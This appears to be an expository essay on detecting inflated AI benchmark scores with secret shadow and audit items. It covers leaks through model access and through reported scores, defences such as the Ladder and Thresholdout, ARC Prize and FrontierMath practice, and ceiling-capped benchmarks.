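The objection about thin evidence is weaker now that researchers have compared NAEP and state trends across most of the country. The point about cheating still holds, because researchers can't use either NAEP or audit items to distinguish cheating from coaching. A teacher who has seen the regular questions in advance can raise scores on those questions but not on the audit items, which produces the same gap as coaching. AI evaluators have the same problem if they compare audit items with public ones, since a leak of the public items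 would also produce a gap. They can avoid it by comparing audit items with matched shadow items, because neither set has leaked.

School systems have not adopted audit items. Koretz wrote in 2020, in a passage quoted by Nonpartisan Education Review, that proposals of this kind had "sparked little additional research and have not affected practice". He and Béguin had foreseen the difficulty, which is that everyone in an accountability system wants scores to rise, and audit items can only leave the gains unchanged or make them look smaller. They thought adoption would require a change of policy or a third party with no stake in the scores. AI developers have a similar reason to prefer benchmarks without audit items.

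### Sensitivity against clarity

The New York team had to choose between two risks. If an audit item stays close to the public pattern, a drop in the score has few possible causes, but the system's tricks may still work and the score may not drop at all. If the item departs further, more of the tricks fail, but other things change too:

> shadow score − audit score = construct gaming + novelty + extra difficulty + different ability + chance

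An audit item that departs further from the public pattern can expose more gaming, but a drop in score on it is less clear evidence of gaming. The drop may instead come from novelty, where the system has the ability but the unfamiliar form of the task confuses it. The item may also be harder, demanding more of the same ability, or it may test a different ability that the construct does not include.

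### Three audit items for a science benchmark

Suppose a multiple-choice science benchmark asks why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one in the same room. The correct option, which is also the longest of the four, is that metal conducts heat away from the hand faster than wood, so the skin cools more quickly. Across the benchmark, the longest option is correct 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The makers write each audit item by altering a shadow item like this one.

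One audit item keeps the same question but shortens the correct option to "Metal conducts heat faster" and makes one wrong option long and detailed.

Suppose the longest option is correct on 40% of the items a model can't answer. If the model knows 60% of the answers and picks the longest option for the rest, it scores 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 76% on both public and shadow items. If the makers of the shadow items gave all four options the same length, the model would have to guess, and would score 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 70% on them. If they always made a wrong option the longest, it would score only 60%.

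The 6-point drop on options of equal length shows how much the habit raised the score compared with guessing. The 16-point drop on reversed items is easier to detect and would need only about a seventh as many items, but it exaggerates the inflation because the habit leads to wrong answers on those items instead of just being useless. A long, detailed wrong answer may also mislead a model that pays no attention to length. Makers could therefore use reversed items to find out whether a model has the habit and equal-length items to measure how much the habit raises its score.

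**The item has no answer options.** The model has to explain in a sentence why the spoon feels colder, so it can't use any trick that depends on options, such as eliminating the implausible ones.

But scores would drop even without gaming. A model that knows 70% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 77.5% with four options and 70% with none. The makers should expect that 7.5-point drop and look for anything beyond it. A larger drop could mean that the model relied on the options, or that the grader rejected correct explanations in unexpected wording. They can check the grader by having people mark a sample of answers. If the grader is sound, a larger drop matters to most users, who don't supply four options with their questions.

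An audit item can set a new task. The prompt describes a student who believes that metal objects in a room are colder than wooden ones, and the model has to propose a measurement that would test this and predict the result. A thermometer should show the same temperature for both once they have been in the room long enough. A model that has only memorised the usual explanation of the spoon may fail.

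A model that understands heat conduction but is poor at planning experiments may also fail this item. If the benchmark's makers defined the construct as knowledge of school physics, the item is an unfair audit item because it requires a different ability. If they defined it as scientific reasoning, the item is a legitimate content audit item, and a low score means that the public score overstated the model's scientific reasoning, even if nobody gamed the benchmark.

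For all three items, the makers should compare the model's drop with those of reference models. If the model loses 16 points on the reversed items and the others lose 2, it probably relies on option length. If every model loses about 20 points on the new task, the task may be harder, or the developers may all have trained for the same style of question.

Koretz and colleagues suggest that future trials compare several audit items for the same regular item, which is easy to do with a model. If the model's score falls as soon as the correct option is made shorter, the most likely cause is dependence on the pattern. If the score holds up with the shorter option and with no options, and falls only on the experiment, the makers should suspect difficulty or a missing ability before gaming.

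## Keeping the shadow set secret while using it

Shadow and audit items become less useful as developers learn about them, and evaluators cannot use them without revealing some information. The items can leak when an evaluator sends them to a developer's servers. Each reported score also reveals information about them, even if no outsider has seen a single item. Both kinds of leak can raise the shadow score, which shrinks the gap and makes an inflated public score harder to detect.

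### Leaks through access

To test a commercial model, an evaluator usually has to send the full text of every item to the company that runs it. Truong and colleagues contrast this with the SAT, where a student can remember only a few questions. The company can log every item and may later train on them by accident, because model owners have trouble recognising benchmark questions in their data and filtering them out, as *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarking, points out.

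Contracts offer some protection. ARC Prize requires every company whose models it tests to agree not to retain the tasks, but it still calls these tasks "semi-private" because testing sends them to those companies.

Such precautions can also change the result. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that scored 76.1% on the public tasks and 72.9% on the semi-private ones. The semi-private run used OpenAI's zero-retention mode, which disables tool calling, and coincided with failures in OpenAI's service. Either could have lowered the score. With 120 tasks in each set, the standard error of the gap is about 5.6 points, so chance alone could also explain the 3-point gap.

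Evaluators can prevent this leak entirely by running the system on their own machines. The ARC Prize competition does this with the hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version of the benchmark. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), an entry runs without internet access on four graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each, for at most 12 hours. That is enough for an open model with 27 billion parameters. But the companies with the strongest models do not hand over their weights, so evaluators cannot use the best-protected items on the systems most people want to know about.

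Graders and transcripts can leak items too. *QuArch* (2025), a computer architecture benchmark, requires any AI grader to run locally or through a provider that guarantees not to train on its inputs. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports an unexpected leak. The team stored a coded fingerprint of each question instead of its text, but a check before release found 5,669 matches with the protected questions across 198 files. The models had restated the questions in their reasoning. Evaluators therefore can't safely publish full transcripts of a shadow run, even though outsiders would need them to check the scores.

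### Leaks through reported scores

Suppose a developer has 100 equally good versions of the model that scored 84% on the public items and 78% on the shadow items. Each version's true success rate is 78%. On 300 shadow items, each score has a standard error of 2.4 points, so if the versions' results vary independently, the best of the 100 will score about 84%. If the developer sees all the shadow scores and releases that version, the gap closes even though the model hasn't improved and the developer hasn't seen any shadow items.

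Versions of one model tend to fail on the same items, which reduces how much the best version's score is inflated. If their results had a correlation of 0.8, that score would be about 2.7 points too high instead of 6.

A developer who combines the scores can gain far more. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on competitions in which entrants submit lists of answers. Suppose the 300 items have yes-or-no answers and an entrant submits 100 answer sheets filled in by coin flips. Slightly under half of the sheets will score above 50%, and those will average about 52.4%. The entrant then answers each item by majority vote among these better sheets. The new sheet will get about 63% right, or about 85% if the entrant starts with 1,000 random sheets, but the same method would get only 50% on fresh items.

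Rounding the scores to whole percentages would not stop this attack. Blum and Hardt show that it works as long as the rounding is no coarser than about 1/√n, where n is the number of items. For 300 items, that is nearly 6 percentage points.

Developers of language models can't copy the attack directly if the evaluator runs the models, because they can't submit lists of answers. But a developer who keeps only the changes that raised the shadow score exploits the same information more slowly.

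### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a margin of 2 points and a previous best of 78%, the Ladder reports 78% for a version that scores 79%, and 82% for one that scores 82%. The entrant learns nothing from small fluctuations, and since the reported score can rise at most about 50 times between 0% and 100%, all the reports together reveal little about the items.

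With k submissions and n items, the worst-case errors grow roughly as follows:

> every score reported: √(k/n)
>
> Ladder: (log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

The Ladder's error depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 makes little difference. The guarantee covers only the best score so far, not the score of every version.

Blum and Hardt tested a variant of the Ladder that sets its own margin. It compares each submission item by item with the previous best and requires an improvement of more than one standard error. In a version of the coin-flip attack on 4,000 random labels, ordinary reporting gave strongly inflated scores, while the Ladder's scores stayed within the range expected by chance. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own method, so honest entrants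 would have lost little.

One weakness is that an entrant can open several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest an alternative that compares each submission with the current holder of each rank, whoever submitted it.

### The reusable holdout

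Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a method called Thresholdout that is even closer to a public-versus-shadow test. They wrote it for analysts with a training set and a held-out set. Applied to a benchmark, it works like this:

1. The developer submits a version, and the evaluator calculates its public and shadow scores.
2. If the gap is below a threshold, such as 4 points plus or minus a small random amount, the developer gets back only the public score. This reveals that the two scores are close and nothing else.
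3. If the gap is larger, the developer gets the shadow score with random noise added, and the evaluator deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the evaluator stops answering.

The noise limits how much any single item can influence the answers, a property known as differential privacy. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of submissions can grow exponentially with the number of held-out items, as long as the number of large gaps grows more slowly than the square of the number of held-out items.

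In a demonstration of Thresholdout, an analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. The analyst chose 500 features that seemed to predict the label in both sets, then tested the resulting classifier on the same held-out set. The reported accuracy was over 63% without Thresholdout, but off by at most about 4 points with it.

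The method needs a well-matched shadow set. If the shadow items were 5 points harder, clean versions would often exceed a 4-point threshold and use up the budget.

Both guarantees also require far more items than most shadow sets have. Blum and Hardt's formula requires about 35,000 items for 95% confidence that the Ladder's error stays below 10 points after 100 submissions. With the settings in its proof, Thresholdout would need over five million items to keep errors within 5 points over 100 submissions, even if only one large gap were allowed. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their demonstration and say the proof's settings are not meant for direct use. These are worst-case figures, and both methods did well in experiments with thousands of items. For a set of 300, both are sensible ways to reveal less, but neither offers a useful guarantee.

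### What the ARC Prize changed

By 2024, the ARC Prize's organisers had reported roughly 10,000 scores from four competitions, all of which used the same 100 private tasks both to give entrants feedback and to decide the results. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) call the resulting risk of overfitting substantial but do not measure how much occurred.

In mid-2024, the organisers first added 100 semi-private tasks for testing commercial models, so that the private tasks never had to leave their machines. They compared scores on these with scores on 400 public tasks. In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) consider a score overfit if the two differ by more than 10 points. This limit is rough, because with so few tasks a system that is not overfit and solves about half of them would exceed it about 7% of the time. One of the seven systems they list exceeded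 it, scoring 62.8% on the public tasks and 47.5% on the semi-private ones, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. But six of the seven did better on the public tasks, and the organisers later acknowledged that these had generally been easier than the private ones.

For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers wrote new tasks and used separate sets for feedback and final scores. The competition's web page, *ARC Prize 2025*, says that the live leaderboard used the semi-private tasks, while the organisers reported scores on the private tasks only once, after the contest closed. Teams also had to publish their code before receiving their official private scores. Entrants made 15,154 submissions that year, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025*, so without this separation the new private tasks could have leaked more in one contest than the old ones had in four years. Because entrants repeatedly received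 scores on the semi-private tasks, those tasks were a public track in the sense used here, and the private tasks were the shadow track.

The organisers matched the public, semi-private and private evaluation tasks so that people's average accuracy differed by at most 1 point between sets. But they preferred to put newly written tasks in the private sets and left previously published ones in the public set. This helps secrecy, but it means the tasks were not assigned at random, and tasks that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for AI systems.

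*ARC-AGI-3*, the 2026 version, no longer matches its public and private sets. It has 25 public environments, which are small games without instructions, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. The private environments are deliberately harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics. The official leaderboard never shows public scores. This design makes construct gaming harder, but it also means that a gap between public and private scores can't be read as a sign of exposure.

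### How often to score and what to publish

A shadow set lasts longest if the evaluator scores each system once, after its release. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with secret items, also offers to test unreleased models in collaboration with their developers. This keeps its leaderboard current, but developers can use the scores to choose which version to release. Evaluators who offer such tests should use separate items for them, as the ARC Prize does, or count each test toward a fixed limit.

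Publishing the gap reveals as much as publishing the shadow score, because anyone can subtract the gap from the public score. A warning that appears only when the gap passes a threshold reveals much less, and Dwork and colleagues show how to calculate how much. Suppose an evaluator checks 20 versions of a system and stops after two warnings. Before the last check, the developer can have seen at most 191 different sequences of results, where each result is either a warning or no warning. Suppose also that the shadow set has a 0.01% chance of giving a misleading result for any version chosen in advance. For the twentieth version, which the developer chose after seeing all the earlier results, that chance is at most 191 times as high, or about 2%.

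But a warning gives the public much less information than a gap with a confidence interval, and readers may mistake the absence of a warning for proof that a system hasn't gamed the benchmark. A reasonable compromise is to publish only warnings while the items are in use, then publish the gaps and their intervals once the items are retired.

Evaluators should decide in advance when to replace the items, such as after a known leak or a set number of reported scores. A time limit also makes sense for items sent to outside servers, since evaluators may never find out about a leak there. If reserve items are available, replacing a third of the set at a time leaves enough old items to check whether the new ones are equally hard. Evaluators can then release the retired items so that outsiders can check their answer keys. These checks matter because OpenAI's audit found that about 30% of SWE-bench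 Pro's public tasks were broken.

### FrontierMath

The dispute over FrontierMath was about who had access to a supposedly private benchmark. OpenAI commissioned the problems from Epoch AI and received most of them with their solutions. Epoch AI did not disclose OpenAI's funding until December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had achieved a record score on the benchmark. Some mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the funding. Epoch AI later acknowledged that it should have been more open, and said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

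The held-back problems are a way to check that promise. Epoch AI keeps 20 problems in the hardest tier entirely from OpenAI, and for 53 easier problems it withholds only the solutions. The comparisons published up to 2026 show no clear sign of inflated scores, but they use too few problems to rule out inflation of several points.

The protection is also limited. A company that has the text of 53 problems could pay mathematicians to solve them, or have its own models try many times and keep the answers that agree. The 20 problems in the hardest tier are also exposed, because testing an OpenAI model on them means sending them to OpenAI's servers. There is no evidence that OpenAI misused any of the problems, but outsiders have to rely on its word. They would not have to trust a developer as much if it neither funded the benchmark nor had access to it.

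### Private content with public design

Outsiders must still trust an independent holder, because they can't see the items. Truong and colleagues note that some organisations build benchmarks while selling access or advice to the companies they rank, which gives them a reason to favour paying clients. The researchers propose keeping the questions, answer keys and scoring thresholds private, but publishing what the test is supposed to measure, how its makers score it and what evidence supports interpreting the scores that way.

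Truong and colleagues' main example is the SAT, for which the College Board publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades in different groups of students. NIST's face recognition tests come fairly close to this model. NIST has no commercial stake in the results, and it publishes its protocols and detailed reports while keeping the images secret. Truong and colleagues rate Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards lower on openness because Scale AI discloses only broad task categories.

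*M-GATE* follows much of this advice. It describes how its items are built and scored, and releases 10 to 20 sample grammar items per language that are never used for scoring. It also compares its AI judges with professional annotators, and argues that readers can therefore trust the scores without inspecting the items. I think this goes too far, because a published method shows how the items were meant to be written, but readers can't tell from it whether 2% or 30% of the answer keys are wrong. *TRUCE* recommends letting an auditor check a private benchmark's quality, which would address this problem. ARC Prize has an academic panel that validates its testing process.

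The organisation that holds the shadow set should neither build the tested systems nor depend on their developers for money. It should publish the design, let an outside auditor inspect a random sample of items, and keep a log of everyone who has had access and every score it has reported.

### When developers know about the shadow track

A developer who knows that a shadow track exists has less reason to memorise public items, because a large gap would be embarrassing. This deterrent is useful, but it does not discourage construct gaming, which raises both scores. A developer who wants a high public score and a small gap would do best to train on thousands of imitations of the public items.

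*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a game between an evaluator and a developer to examine whether unpredictable tests would help. A "task" in this game can be a whole kind of problem. If the evaluator draws one task at random from a secret collection, the developer does best by preparing for everything that might be in it, including tasks the evaluator doesn't have. The more closely the developer's guesses about the collection match what society needs, the better the result.

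A score based on one task is very noisy, so the evaluator will want to use more. But the developer sees the tasks after each round and gradually learns what the evaluator tends to choose. Truong and colleagues prove a limit on how much society can lose as a result:

> loss ≤ 4B × m/(m + F)

where m is the number of tasks revealed so far, F is the number of possible tasks, and B is the largest difference in score between any two models on any task. With 1,000 possible tasks and 10 revealed in each round, the limit is 0.36B after ten rounds. Revealing five per round would halve the speed of the leak but roughly double the variance of each score.

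The loss can never exceed B, so the formula's upper limit is of no use once m reaches a third of F, which takes about 33 rounds in this example. An upper limit also doesn't prove that leakage causes any loss. The proof assumes that the developer knows every possible task and starts with accurate beliefs about which ones matter. As a remedy, Truong and colleagues propose that evaluators keep adding tasks that they learn about from outside, so that the test moves closer to what society needs.

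Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) use a computer simulation to explore the wider effects of secrecy in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. The simulation has six AI developers, 51 groups of consumers and 13 benchmarks, and it covers 40 simulated months. In some runs language models decide how the developers invest, and in others fixed rules do. Each developer has six abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge. Benchmark scores and user satisfaction are both weighted sums of these abilities, but with different weights.

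In the runs with language models, replacing public benchmarks with private ones narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on 10 of the 13 benchmarks. In all ten runs, it widened the gap on the other three, which covered clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and following instructions.

Dave and colleagues gave the private items slightly different weights from the public ones. Suppose a developer's model scores 80 on reasoning and 50 on knowledge. A clinical benchmark that weights knowledge at 0.65 and reasoning at 0.35 gives it 60.5. If the private items weight the two equally, it gets 65, although it serves its users no better.

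When the private items had exactly the same weights as the public ones, the gap on each benchmark widened in 40% to 70% of runs, so secrecy alone had no consistent effect. The simulation can't show that secrecy is useless, because it represents memorisation, training for the test and differences in item writing as a single change in weights. It illustrates how a poorly matched private set can reward the wrong ability. Dave and colleagues present their results as hypotheses to test on real leaderboards.

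### CapBencher: an alarm without a secret set

*CapBencher* (2026) instead proposes that benchmark makers publish every item but limit the score an honest system can reach. They give each item several correct answers and count only one, chosen at random. For example, an item could ask a system to compute 17 × 3 and add either 0 or 1. Both 51 and 52 are correct, but the answer key contains only 52.

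With two correct answers per item, even a perfect system should score about 50%, because the item doesn't show which answer the makers chose for the key. On 1,000 items, the standard error is 1.6 points, so a score of 55% is more than three standard errors above that ceiling. A system that scores 55% has almost certainly had access to the key, directly or through repeated scoring. *CapBencher* reports that the altered benchmarks still rank models in the same order.

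The alarm misses many leaks, however. Suppose a system can really solve a share a of the items and has memorised the published answers to a share s. Its score is

> s + (1 − s) × a/2

A system that can solve 90% of the items exceeds the 50% ceiling once it has memorised about 9% of the answers. One that can solve 60% has to memorise about 29%, and until then the ceiling test doesn't detect its inflated score. The test also misses construct gaming, and it misses a developer who trains on the leaked questions with both correct answers, because the resulting score approaches the ceiling without exceeding it.

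The ceiling also makes honest comparisons less precise. Two systems that can solve 80% and 70% of the items would score about 40% and 35%. Detecting that 5-point gap on separate samples takes around five times as many items as detecting the original 10-point gap.

Makers can detect more by combining the ceiling with a shadow set. If the system that can solve 60% of the items has memorised 20% of the public answers, it would score 68% on ordinary public items and 60% on ordinary shadow items. On items with two correct answers, it would score 44% and 30%. The public score is below the ceiling, so it would not raise an alarm, but the gap between the public and shadow scores grows from 8 points to 14.
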